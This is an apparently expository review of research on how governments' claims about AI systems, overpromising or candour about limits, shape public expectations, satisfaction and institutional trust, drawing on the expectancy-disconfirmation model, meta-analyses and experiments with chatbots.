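# Public expectations of government AI and trust in institutions: overpromising, visible failure and honest communication about limits

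## The question and the terms it needs

Government AI is any artificial intelligence system that a public body uses to inform people, to make or support decisions about them, or to do its own internal work. Governments usually announce these systems with claims about what they will do, and people then judge the systems, and sometimes the government, against those claims. Scholars of public administration have studied such judgements since the early 2000s, mostly for ordinary services such as refuse collection and roads. Their findings are relevant to how much an agency should promise when it launches an AI system.

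In a hypothetical case, two agencies in neighbouring regions buy the same chatbot to answer questions about benefits. The boastful agency tells the public that the chatbot can answer any question. The candid agency says that it covers ten topics and is wrong about one time in ten. In the same week, a claimant in each region asks whether a part-time job will affect her payments, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that it will not. Both women have to repay money, and the local newspapers print the story. Which agency loses more trust?

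The easy answer is the boastful agency, because the error shows that its claim was false. The candid agency told people to expect errors. If its chatbot gives a thousand answers a week, about a hundred will be wrong, so one bad answer in the newspaper is no more than it forecast.

The candid agency also has problems. Its claimant lost just as much money. Many newspaper readers will never have seen either announcement, and some of those who did will ask why the agency released a tool that it knew would mislead one person in ten. High expectations may also do some good. *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* analyzed a New York City survey and advised urban managers to promote high expectations among citizens as well as good services. The study measured satisfaction, not trust, and a survey is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, but it is reason enough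 not to assume that modest claims are always safer.

Few people may believe the boast in the first place. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries about six possible benefits of government use of AI, including lower costs, fair treatment and protection of personal data. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), an average of 35% of respondents were confident of none of the six. Someone who never believed the boast would not feel cheated by the wrong answer, though she may take it as proof that she was right to doubt it.

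### Expectations, performance and satisfaction

An expectation of a public service can be predictive, meaning what a person thinks the service will be like, or normative, meaning what she thinks it ought to be like. A claimant may predict an hour's wait on the benefits telephone line and still think it ought to answer within five minutes. James (2011), in *Managing Citizens' Expectations of Public Service Performance*, brought this distinction into public administration, using the term "positive" for predictive expectations.

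The announcements in the chatbot case mainly affect people's predictions. The candid agency may well persuade a claimant that one answer in ten will be wrong, but this does not persuade her that the error rate is acceptable. She may think that an office that controls her income should get its own rules right.

The two kinds of expectation may affect people differently. In the experiment in *Everything Is Relative*, 972 US residents read short invented scenarios about a service and then rated it. People with higher normative expectations were clearly less satisfied, while predictive expectations had hardly any relation to satisfaction. If the same holds for government AI, a boast that raises only predictions would do little to reduce satisfaction when the system disappoints, and a warning that lowers only predictions would do little to protect it. A boast would do more harm if it also raised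 people's idea of what the agency owes them. These effects are hard to measure, however. The experiment in *Interpreting expectations* showed that citizens understand questions about their expectations in very different ways, so a survey answer about what someone "expects" may be a forecast, a demand or some mixture.

Perceived performance is how well a person thinks a service did, which can differ greatly from its measured performance. The chatbot is right nine times in ten in both regions, but the two claimants know it from one serious error, and that error is all newspaper readers know about it.

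Satisfaction is a person's evaluation of a service she has received or observed. The leading account of it is the expectancy-disconfirmation model, which scholars of public administration borrowed from consumer research. In the model, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe it in *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, citizens compare a service's performance with what they expected, and they are satisfied if perceived performance meets or exceeds the expectation. The gap between performance and expectation is called disconfirmation, which is negative when the service falls short of expectations and positive when it exceeds them.

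### Trust, and what people trust

Institutional trust is a person's belief that a public body is competent and honest and acts in the public's interest, including in matters she has no experience of. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) defines it similarly, as people's belief that an institution will "act consistently with their expectation of positive behaviour". "Expectation" here means general confidence in the institution's conduct, not a forecast about one service.

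Trust therefore covers more than satisfaction. Someone can be pleased with the passport office and distrust the government that runs it. The OECD asks about the two separately. About two thirds of recent users were satisfied with administrative services in 2025, while 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government. Most research on expectations has measured satisfaction, so it only partly answers the question about the two agencies.

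Trust also differs from trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party. A good publicity campaign may raise trust in an agency without making it more trustworthy. In the chatbot case, the candid agency was the more honest of the two, even if a poll the following week shows that it lost more trust.

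People also usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of trust as "A trusts B to do X". A claimant may trust an agency to pay her on the right day without trusting it to choose software.

The same entry distinguishes trust from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed when it breaks, but they would not say it had betrayed them, because betrayal requires trust. On this view, the chatbot's wrong answer about part-time work is a disappointment, while the false announcement may be a betrayal, because officials chose the words. Some philosophers reject the distinction. They hold that trusting someone is simply judging that the risk of relying on them is low, so a broken promise matters only as evidence that the agency is riskier to rely on than it seemed. The two views lead to different predictions. If betrayal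 is something separate, an overclaim should reduce trust by more than the poor service alone would. If trust is only an estimate of risk, people should mind the overclaim only as much as it gives them reason to raise that estimate.

"Trust in government AI" can also refer to trust in the system, in the agency that runs it or in government as a whole. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found "trust" used for everything from the reliability of a system to confidence in institutions and developers. The word appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. Biały and colleagues warn that without clearer terms, policymakers may misread the attitudes they hope to change.

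Trust varies with the institution people are asked about. According to OECD survey figures, 40% of people trust their national government, compared with 45% for the national civil service, 46% for local government and 63% for the police. The gap is much wider in France, where local government scores 30 points above the national one. Satisfaction with services is also much more closely related to trust in the civil service and local government than to trust in the national government. A failed benefits chatbot could therefore damage trust in the agency that runs it without much changing opinion of the cabinet.

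Within a country, people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but the OECD found that people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic than people in low-trust ones. One algorithm's failure can also reduce trust in others, because people sometimes infer that those will fail too, a tendency known as algorithmic transference.

### Kinds of government AI

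The 200 projects in the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* fall under four activities: services to the public, internal operations, oversight and policymaking. The first two are the most common. Grouping systems by how people come into contact with them is more useful for studying expectations.

Information chatbots are the simplest case. The OECD (2025) lists answering citizens' queries and helping with forms as typical uses. People can phone instead of using a chatbot, so what the agency says about it affects who uses it and how much they rely on its answers. A claimant who believes the boastful agency may act on an answer she would otherwise have checked.

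People cannot decline to be scored for fraud. Systems that score or decide cases are used for tax returns, benefit claims and bail decisions, and the people concerned may not know that one exists until a letter arrives. They will often have no predictive expectation of the system, so their normative expectations, that the state should treat them fairly and hear their appeals, matter most. Such systems can also do much greater harm. The OECD cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an AI system led the authorities to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud and disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background.

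In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some run by humans and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency gains raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that the AI's decisions were hard to understand or challenge, or that the state could no longer do without AI. The study is unusual in measuring trust, but its participants were judging scenarios and had no case of their own at stake.

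Staff tools, which summarise documents or search records, are the furthest from public view. Most people will never see one in use, so their expectations come from ministers' statements about savings and from the news, and they are likely to hear about a tool only when it has made a mistake.

All of these are now common. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 OECD countries use AI in at least one area of government. In the United States, the official inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 federal uses, excluding those of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Estimates of growth since 2024 differ because they start from different totals for that year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts growth at 105%, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington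 think tank Brookings, puts it at 69%. Brookings also cautions that agencies report their own uses and that clearer reporting rules account for some of the increase.

Many of the uses in the inventory are not yet working services. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a stated stage of development were still pilots or had not yet started. Agencies classed 445 of the total as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. In 2025 Wuttke and colleagues described direct experience of AI-enabled government services as still rare. Many people must therefore be judging government AI by what officials and journalists say about it, so the wording of an announcement matters more than it would for a service that everybody uses.

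### The two claims under test

Overpromising means publicly claiming more for a system than the evidence available at the time supports. A visible failure is an error or breakdown that the public learns of, whatever the agency promised beforehand. The first claim under test is that overpromising harms trust more than visible failure does.

The two agencies alone cannot settle it, because both of them failed. A fair test needs a third agency, as candid as the candid one, whose chatbot makes no public error. Write T for average trust in an agency after these events. Then:

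cost of the overpromise = T(candid, error) − T(boastful, error)

cost of the failure = T(candid, no error) − T(candid, error)

The claim is true if overpromising reduces trust more than the failure itself does. A study that only compares agencies that overpromised with candid ones, after both have failed, measures the trust lost through overpromising but not the trust lost through the failure.

The second claim is that candour about limits protects trust. Candour here means calibrated communication, that is, public statements that match a system's measured performance, including its known errors. The right comparison is with an agency that says nothing about limits. Candour may save some trust after a public error, but it may lower trust if no error ever becomes public. Suppose, using invented figures, that candour saves four points on a trust scale when an error becomes public and loses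 one point when none does. If p is the probability of a public error, candour leaves expected trust higher than silence when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one in five. This calculation leaves out one effect that favours candour. Claimants who know that one answer in ten is wrong may check before they act, and fewer errors would then reach the newspapers.

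## How the expectancy-disconfirmation model explains satisfaction

The expectancy-disconfirmation model began as an account of how consumers judge what they buy. Richard Oliver, a marketing scholar, developed it in articles published in 1977 and 1980. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), he proposed that satisfaction depends on a person's prior expectation and on disconfirmation. The expectation sets a starting point, and disconfirmation raises or lowers satisfaction from there. Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of a flu inoculation, and it held both for people who had the injection and for people who did not. The second result is useful here because many of those who judge a government chatbot will never have used it.

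Gregg Van Ryzin's 2004 New York study, *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services*, applied the model to city services and found that expectations, and especially disconfirmation, did much to shape satisfaction. He advised managers to encourage high expectations. Van de Walle (2018), however, writes in *Explaining citizen satisfaction and dissatisfaction with public services* that, under the model, citizens who approach a service with very high expectations are likely to be less satisfied than those who expect less. The model allows for either result because high expectations can raise satisfaction by some routes and lower it by others, such as by making disappointment more likely.

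### The six links

The model has four quantities: expectations, perceived performance, disconfirmation and satisfaction. One link joins each pair, which makes six.

Perceived performance affects satisfaction directly. A claimant who gets a quick, correct answer about her benefits is glad to have it, whatever she expected.

Disconfirmation, the gap between expectations and performance, also affects satisfaction. Two claimants can have the same experience and feel differently about it because one expected worse and the other expected better. According to Van Ryzin's *Citizen expectations and government performance*, the model's central idea is that this gap should predict satisfaction better than performance alone.

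Disconfirmation, the gap between expectations and perceived performance, becomes more positive as perceived performance improves and more negative as expectations rise. If an agency says its chatbot can answer any question, even a fairly good chatbot will fall short. The case against overpromising rests on this effect of expectations on disconfirmation.

Expectations can also raise satisfaction without any comparison with performance. Psychologists call this assimilation: people's later judgements stay close to what they already believed. A claimant who thought well of the chatbot beforehand may say she is satisfied partly because she has not changed her mind. Schiebler's (2019) dissertation, *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, pooled earlier consumer studies and found this effect, although perceived performance mattered more.

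The remaining link is between expectations and perceived performance. Someone who has heard that the chatbot is excellent may read a vague answer as a careful one. Some analysts treat this link as an effect of expectations, while others treat it only as a correlation, because a service that has been good for years will produce both high expectations and good ratings.

An announcement that raises expectations therefore lowers satisfaction through disconfirmation, and raises it both directly and through perceived performance. Van Ryzin's 2004 advice makes sense if the two favourable effects together outweigh the unfavourable one. But the favourable effects probably depend on people having some room to interpret how well the service performed. A claimant who has had to repay money knows that the chatbot's answer was wrong, so her earlier good opinion of the chatbot can do little to improve her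 view of it.

### The algebra of a subtracted gap

The simplest way to measure disconfirmation is to ask people to rate their expectations and the performance on the same scale, and then to subtract one rating from the other. Write E for expectations, P for perceived performance and S for satisfaction. Leaving aside for now the link between E and P, the model is:

S = aE + bP + c(P − E)

Here a is the direct effect of expectations, b is the direct effect of performance, and c is the effect of the gap. Collecting the terms gives:

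S = (a − c)E + (b + c)P

At a given level of perceived performance, a boast that raises expectations lowers satisfaction if c, the effect of disconfirmation (perceived performance minus expectations), is larger than a, the direct effect of expectations. If a is larger, the boast raises satisfaction.

Suppose the two claimants who got the same wrong answer both rate the chatbot 4 out of 10. The boastful agency's claimant had expected a 9 and the candid agency's claimant had expected a 6, so their gaps are −5 and −2. If a is 0.3, b is 0.3 and c is 0.4, their satisfaction scores are 1.9 and 2.2, so satisfaction is slightly lower after the boast. If a is 0.5, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2, the scores are 4.7 and 3.8, and the boastful agency's claimant is more satisfied even though the chatbot disappointed her more.

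A survey that calculates disconfirmation by subtracting E from P can estimate only two numbers, the weight on E and the weight on P, so it cannot determine a, b and c separately. If the two weights are −0.1 and 0.7, they fit the first set of values above, but they fit a = 0, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1 equally well. They also fit a = −0.1, b = 0.7 and c = 0, which would mean that nobody compares performance with expectations. A larger sample would not help, because P − E adds no information to E and P.

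An analyst can get round the problem by assuming one of the links is zero, but the answer then depends on which link she chooses. If she drops the direct effect of performance, the same two numbers give c = 0.7 and a = 0.6. Expectations now seem to have a large, favourable direct effect, but each extra point of expectation still lowers satisfaction by 0.1 overall, so this result is not a reason for the agency to raise them.

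An agency deciding what to promise needs to know the difference a − c, but not a and c separately. It also needs to know whether expectations change perceived performance. If each extra point of expectation adds d points to perceived performance, the total effect of expectations on satisfaction becomes (a − c) + d(b + c). With the figures above, this is positive when d is greater than one seventh, so a small effect of expectations on perceived performance would be enough for a boast to raise satisfaction.

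### Asking people about the gap directly

The alternative is to ask people about the gap itself. Researchers typically ask how a service compared with what the person expected, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", and call the answer perceived disconfirmation. It can differ from the subtracted figure. A person may rate her expectation at 7 and the performance at 6, and still say that the service was about what she expected. Because the two ratings do not determine the answer, an analyst can estimate a, b and c separately.

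Van Ryzin used both measures in *Testing the expectancy disconfirmation model of citizen satisfaction with local government* (2006), which repeated his New York study with an online survey of a national panel. The results confirmed the basic model when he subtracted expectations from performance, but not when he used the direct question. He concluded that this put the policy implications of his earlier study in doubt. Those implications included the advice to encourage high expectations, so managers who rely on the 2004 article have reason to read the 2006 one too.

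Measuring disconfirmation by subtracting expectations from performance builds part of the predicted result into the data. If expectations and performance have the same variance across respondents and a correlation of r, then the correlation between expectations and the subtracted gap is −√((1 − r)/2). When r is 0.3, this is −0.59, so the strong negative link that the model predicts would appear even if no respondent ever compared performance with expectations.

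Asking people directly how a service compared with their expectations has a different problem. *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, an appendix to a meta-analysis of consumer research, lists the correlations found in each study. In a 2013 survey by Morgeson of 1,450 people about the US federal government, the correlation between expectations and the directly reported gap was +0.54. In a 2004 study by Johns and colleagues, which calculated the gap by subtraction, it was −0.60. The positive correlation is hard to reconcile with the model, since people who expected more should be less likely to say that a service exceeded their expectations.

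The most likely explanation is that people answer such questions from a general liking or disliking of the service. A satisfied person says the service was good, it was better than she expected, and she had expected it to be good. In Morgeson's survey, the reported gap correlated at 0.83 with satisfaction and 0.77 with perceived performance, so the three questions may have measured nearly the same thing. Some questionnaires make this worse. One airline survey in the appendix counted agreement with "I was treated like royalty" as evidence of disconfirmation, although the statement does not mention expectations.

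Van de Walle points out that early studies biased their measurements by asking about expectations and satisfaction in the same survey, and doubts whether people have clear expectations before they use a service. Someone who has just had a good experience may remember having expected one, so high expectations would appear to raise satisfaction when they were partly a product of the experience. Researchers can avoid this by setting expectations themselves before showing people a service, as Van Ryzin did in a 2013 experiment, but this is less like a real encounter. In two consumer experiments by Churchill and Surprenant in 1982, the correlation between expectations and satisfaction was only 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.54 in Morgeson's survey.

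A more recent survey suggests that expectations play a minor role when researchers use direct questions. *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model in the analysis of citizen satisfaction in depopulated regions* covers satisfaction with rural development policy in the parts of Spain that have lost much of their population. Perceived disconfirmation had the largest effect on satisfaction, and the results did not confirm that expectations were a primary driver. The researchers fitted the model with two different measures of expectations and found that predictive expectations improved it. In the scenario experiment *Everything Is Relative*, by contrast, normative expectations mattered and predictive ones hardly did. The results may differ because the survey asked residents about real policies, while the experiment used invented services.

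### What the pooled studies add up to

Because these results depend so much on method, an average over many studies is more useful than any one of them. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of the model for public services, pooling 163 correlations from 24 samples in 17 studies. They concluded that the evidence supports the model, but that research design affects the results and the studies cover too narrow a range of services.

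Their pooled figures make it possible to estimate whether higher expectations help or hurt overall. The figures are in standard deviations, so that 0.5 means that a typical-sized difference in one quantity goes with half a typical-sized difference in the other. To get the effect of expectations through disconfirmation, multiply the two links along the way, then add the direct effect:

expectations: 0.157 + (−0.248 × 0.397) = 0.157 − 0.098 ≈ 0.06

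performance: 0.318 + (0.467 × 0.397) = 0.318 + 0.185 ≈ 0.50

On these figures, higher expectations raise satisfaction very slightly overall. Their negative effect through disconfirmation cancels about three fifths of their positive direct effect. Perceived performance has more than eight times as much effect, so a fall of about an eighth of a standard deviation in perceived performance would cancel the gain from raising expectations by one standard deviation. If promising more leads an agency to release a worse system, or to release it sooner, satisfaction is likely to fall overall.

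This calculation is an illustration based on pooled figures, and a model fitted to all the data at once might give different results. Zhang and colleagues averaged each link separately, so the figure for a direct effect may already include part of an indirect one. The calculation also leaves out any effect of expectations on perceived performance, and it covers satisfaction but not trust.

The net figure for expectations, +0.06, would also turn negative if the link from expectations to disconfirmation were stronger than about −0.40, instead of −0.248, and the other links were unchanged. Individual services could easily fall on either side of that line, because results differ greatly between studies. Zhang and colleagues found heterogeneity near 99%, which means that almost all of this variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Large samples can push this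 percentage up even when the differences are moderate, but here it is a good reason not to treat +0.06 as a forecast for any particular service.

Consumer research provides a check because it has more data and a properly fitted model. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025) reviews studies of goods and services, including a few public ones. It covers 184 independent samples, and its appendix fits all the links in the model together.

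| Link | Public services (pooled separately) | Consumer studies (fitted together) |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations to disconfirmation | −0.248 | −0.015 |
| Expectations to satisfaction | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| Performance to disconfirmation | 0.467 | 0.553 |
| Performance to satisfaction | 0.318 | 0.349 |
| Disconfirmation to satisfaction | 0.397 | 0.368 |
| *Total effect of expectations* | *0.06* | *0.11* |
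| *Total effect of performance* | *0.50* | *0.55* |

The two sets of figures are close except in the first row. In the consumer studies, the estimated effect of expectations on disconfirmation, controlling for performance, is close to zero and not statistically significant. This may be because most of these studies asked people directly about the gap between expectations and performance, which can produce positive correlations, as in Morgeson's survey, that cancel the negative ones. The average correlation between expectations and disconfirmation implied by the model is about 0.15, but the standard deviation between studies is about 0.30, so negative correlations are not unusual.

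Schiebler and colleagues' model also includes a sixth link, between expectations and perceived performance, which have a correlation of 0.30. If that correlation arose entirely because expectations improve people's view of performance, the total effect of expectations on satisfaction would rise from 0.11 to about 0.27. If it arose because good services produce both, the total would stay at 0.11. These data cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because the model has as many coefficients as there are correlations and would fit either one perfectly. Expectations formed over years of good service may go with high satisfaction, but an agency would not necessarily get the same benefit from a press release.

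### Over time, and with AI services

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single point in time. *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* (2024) replicated the findings of Van Ryzin's 2006 study, then surveyed the same 654 people in Hong Kong four times. Their satisfaction was fairly stable. Expectations influenced it, but the effect could be modest and temporary, while people's view of current service quality carried over into their later satisfaction. If the same is true of government AI, both the benefit and the harm of a launch announcement should fade, and later satisfaction should depend more on how well people think the system worked. The study measured only satisfaction, not trust.

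So far, few studies have tested the model on AI services. The consumer appendix includes a 2019 survey by Brill, Munoz and Miller of 244 users of digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Expectations correlated at 0.83 with both satisfaction and the reported gap. Users who had expected the most were therefore the most likely to say that the assistant had beaten their expectations, which again suggests that one general attitude shaped all the answers.

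A survey of Seoul residents who had used Seoul Talk, the city government's chatbot, has a similar weakness. In *How Emotional Perception Moderates Public Expectation and Satisfaction With Seoul Government Chatbot*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that higher expectations went with greater satisfaction, most clearly among the less satisfied users, and that the link was stronger when people felt the chatbot responded to them with positive emotion. This agrees with Van Ryzin's 2004 advice, but the respondents had already used the chatbot, so good experiences may have raised the expectations they reported. The study is therefore not evidence that the city could raise satisfaction by making larger claims.

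An experiment from July 2026 comes closer to testing that, although it used commercial AI models and not a public service. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. Beforehand, a third saw a page accurately describing the model they would use, a third saw a description of a better model, and a third saw a description of a worse one. They then used their assigned model to help them produce an image, write a message to an employer and invent humorous acronyms.

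The description changed what people thought of the model before they began. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, the average rating was 5.46 among people who had seen an inflated description, 5.33 for an accurate one and 4.79 for one that undersold the model. Underselling the model lowered its rating much more than exaggerating raised it. On a second scale, for usefulness and ease of use, all the differences were small.

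Using the model then narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. People who had read the inflated description lowered their ratings, and people who had read the modest one raised theirs. Those who had read an accurate description also became slightly less favourable. Morabito and colleagues see the remaining gap as a problem for theories of disconfirmation, which in their view predict that experience should erase the first impression. The gap is less of a problem for the six-link model, in which higher expectations directly raise satisfaction, so some of the first impression should persist.

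Whether people said the AI model had met their expectations was the strongest predictor of the change in their impression on one scale and the joint strongest on the other. An increase of one standard deviation in these answers went with an increase of about half a standard deviation in that change (0.47 on one scale and 0.50 on the other). The quality of the work people produced with the AI model had almost no relation to the change. This does not show that performance is unimportant, because the expectancy-disconfirmation model concerns perceived performance, and the researchers had an AI judge score the work instead of asking participants how good they thought it was. The judge also agreed only weakly with human raters, who agreed only weakly with one another, and noisy scores make any real relationship look weaker.

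The researchers calculated the change by subtracting each person's rating before use from their rating afterwards, which creates another form of the subtraction problem. People who started high because of an inflated description had more room to fall, so part of the downward revision reflects their high starting point.

Expectations also affected how people worked. In the acronym task, people given the inflated description handed in text about twice as close to the model's own wording as people given the modest one did. Across the three tasks, the quality of the results depended on the model's actual capability, and the description made no measurable difference. Morabito and colleagues suggest that this is because the model generated the output however people prompted it. They contrast this with studies of advice, in which people decide whether to accept a system's answer, so misplaced trust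 leads to mistakes. A benefits claimant who copies a chatbot's answer onto a form without checking it is more like the people in the advice studies.

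## Where expectations of government AI come from

The case against overpromising depends on an agency's claims changing what people expect. If claimants already think a government chatbot will be poor, or ignore what officials say about it, neither boasts nor warnings will change their expectations. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary services such as schools and town halls. It suggests that officials can slightly change how good people think a service will be, but can hardly change how good they demand it to be.

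### Facts, promises and past performance

In a field experiment in local government, James told citizens how well services had performed. News of excellent performance raised their predictive expectations (how well they thought services would perform), and news of poor performance lowered them by more. Neither changed their normative expectations (how well they thought services should perform). James adds that this works with information that citizens find credible. They may not find the launch announcement for a government AI system credible.

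An agency can therefore lower the accuracy people predict without lowering the accuracy they think they are owed. A claimant who reads the agency's candid statement may lower her prediction from 99 right answers in 100 to 90 and still think the office owes her 99.

In a separate observational study, James found that better past performance went with higher forecasts and with higher "high" normative expectations, which are roughly people's ideals for a service. Past performance was unrelated to their "low" normative expectations, roughly the least they would accept. James concluded that citizens who get poor service are more likely to become dissatisfied and respond than to lower their standards and put up with it.

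Normative expectations are not completely fixed. In *Everything Is Relative*, telling people how a service compared with others generally affected their forecasts much more than their demands, but it could affect both. A boast may also raise demands in a way that James's experiment did not test, because it supplied facts about past performance and no promises. Larsen (2016), in *Citizen Satisfaction*, suggests that people's idea of what a service ought to do depends partly on what they believe is possible, and that politicians' promises may contribute to that belief. A claimant who hears that the chatbot can answer any question may start to think that a competent agency's chatbot should.

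A new AI system also differs from the services in these studies because it has no track record. The closest test of how new initiatives and past performance affect expectations is a survey experiment with 1,307 Dutch parents of schoolchildren. In *Performance information, expectations and satisfaction with public service delivery*, van der Voet and van den Bekerom (2025) gave parents information about a primary school's past performance and about new initiatives to involve parents in its work. Past performance affected parents' expectations, but the initiatives did not. Higher expectations also made satisfaction fall more when performance later declined.

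This is a warning to agencies that hope a launch will change their reputation, but plans to involve parents are not promises of better results. Parents also know what schools are like, whereas people who have never used a benefits chatbot have to base their expectations on something else, such as the agency's telephone line or the last chatbot they tried.

### How long expectations last

Economists have a simple model of how people learn from experience, called adaptive expectations. After each encounter, a person moves her forecast part of the way towards what happened:

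new expectation = old expectation + k × (performance − old expectation)

Here k is between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly a claimant learns. Suppose she would have expected 5 out of 10, the boastful agency's announcement raises this to 8, and the chatbot performs at 5 every time. If k is 0.3, her expectation is 7.1 after one use and about 6.5 after two, so about half the effect of the boast has gone. If k is 0.05, it takes about 14 uses to lose half.

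Evidence from Danish school parents suggests that people revise their expectations slowly. Hjortskov (2019), in *Citizen Expectations and Satisfaction Over Time*, followed individual parents in Aarhus across two satisfaction surveys, in 2011 and 2013. Parents' expectations in the first survey strongly predicted their expectations in the second, while their view of the school's performance had a less consistent influence. The surveys had about 18,000 respondents, and Hjortskov linked their answers to administrative records, as he describes in his dissertation (under the surname Larsen).

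One study tested whether satisfying people raises their later expectations, which would make every improvement partly self-defeating. One extra point of satisfaction on a five-point scale raised expectations two years later by between 0.014 and 0.057 points, and the effect was not statistically significant in a comparison of children within the same family. The effect was small enough that an agency need not hold back a good service for fear of raising expectations.

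Stable expectations are hard for an announcement to shift, but any shift may last. Hjortskov suggests that expectations may also be stable because people's answers include their values and beliefs about how a service should perform. In *Personality traits in citizen expectations towards public services*, Hjortskov found that more agreeable, conscientious and open people had higher normative expectations, and more extraverted people had lower ones. None of these traits was related to predictive expectations.

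### What a number or a comparison can do

*Experimental evidence on the determinants of citizens' expectations toward public services*, by Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, reports three Italian experiments on how much a single piece of information changes people's expectations. In the first, 2,438 people imagined applying to their town hall for an electronic identity card. Each read that the wait for an appointment was either much shorter or much longer than a benchmark, which was either the wait in most other towns or the wait most citizens think is right. They then estimated their own wait in days.

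People who read "much longer" expected to wait 3.97 days more than people who read "much shorter". The choice of benchmark made no reliable difference. The average estimate was 29 days, with a standard deviation of 25, so the message accounted for less than 1% of the variation in what people expected, and nearly all of the variation came from differences between people that existed before they read it.

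The researchers then told participants that the wait was either 27 or 55 days and asked how satisfied they were, from 0 to 10. The shorter wait raised satisfaction by 1.17 points. At any given wait, each extra day a person had expected was associated with 0.06 more points, so a four-day shift in expectations would correspond to about a quarter of a point. The message's effect may be even smaller, since most of the differences in expectation existed before anyone read it. A repeat of the experiment with 538 people, in which the message moved forecasts by 4.89 days, first asked how long a wait they would find acceptable. Once the researchers accounted for that answer, the predicted wait had no significant direct link with satisfaction, but the gap between predicted and actual waits was still significantly linked to it.

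The same 538 people also took part in a test of anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen. They looked for ten seconds at a blank screen, the number 50 or the number 500, then guessed how many days an imaginary town took to process applications. The average guesses were 11, 16 and 50 days respectively. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

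Bellé and colleagues report that the seemingly dramatic effect of the 500 came from a higher proportion of people answering exactly 500. If the rest guessed about 11 days, like those who saw a blank screen, a dozen people out of 148 would have been enough to produce it. A dozen people copying a number is weak evidence that irrelevant figures shift everyone's forecasts, but it does suggest that some people with nothing else to go on will adopt the only number they see. They might do the same with a minister's figure for the hours an AI tool will save.

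### Judging an AI system as if it were a person

People also form expectations of AI from single examples of what it gets right and wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI as they would judge another person, assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. An error on an easy question therefore makes the system seem poor.

A human who gets an easy question wrong is more likely to be incompetent than one who gets a hard question wrong. Suppose half of a benefits office's clerks are good and half are weak. Good clerks get an easy question wrong 2% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while weak clerks get them wrong 20% and 80% of the time. A clerk who gets the easy question wrong then has about a 9% chance of being good (2 ÷ 22), and one who gets the hard question wrong has a 38% chance (50 ÷ 130). Suppose also that good and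 poor chatbots are equally common, and that a good one is wrong 10% of the time and a poor one 30%, however hard the question is for a person. A chatbot that makes an error then has a 25% chance of being good, so someone who judges it as they would a clerk will be too harsh after an easy mistake and too lenient after a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and its success had no relation to how many people found a problem difficult. They then paid 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their forecast by about 6.5 percentage points for a person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. They expected problems that were harder for people to be harder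 for ChatGPT too, though on these problems they were not. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Its successors are far better at mathematics, but the finding concerns how people reason, and it applies wherever an AI system's mistakes do not follow the human pattern.

The researchers also ran a field experiment with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its failures, using pairs of answers that other parents had rated equally useless. In an invented example of such a pair, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and the other recommends baby food. Parents who saw failures like the baby food answer lost 75% more trust in the chatbot than those who saw failures like the installation answer. When offered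 a link to the chatbot or to some articles, 39% of the baby food group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the installation group. The shares who went on to use it were 1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people, so the result for actual use is fragile. The experiment measured trust in the chatbot, not in an institution.

Whether an AI system fails affects how people judge it, but how much the ease of the task matters is less certain. In three experiments in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI system mark people near railway tracks and rated its performance. Missing a person who was barely visible cut ratings by about 30 points, and missing one who was easy to see cut them by about 12 points more. Ratings were no higher when the system found fifteen people than when it found the only one there. A chatbot may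 likewise get little credit for the number of questions it answers correctly.

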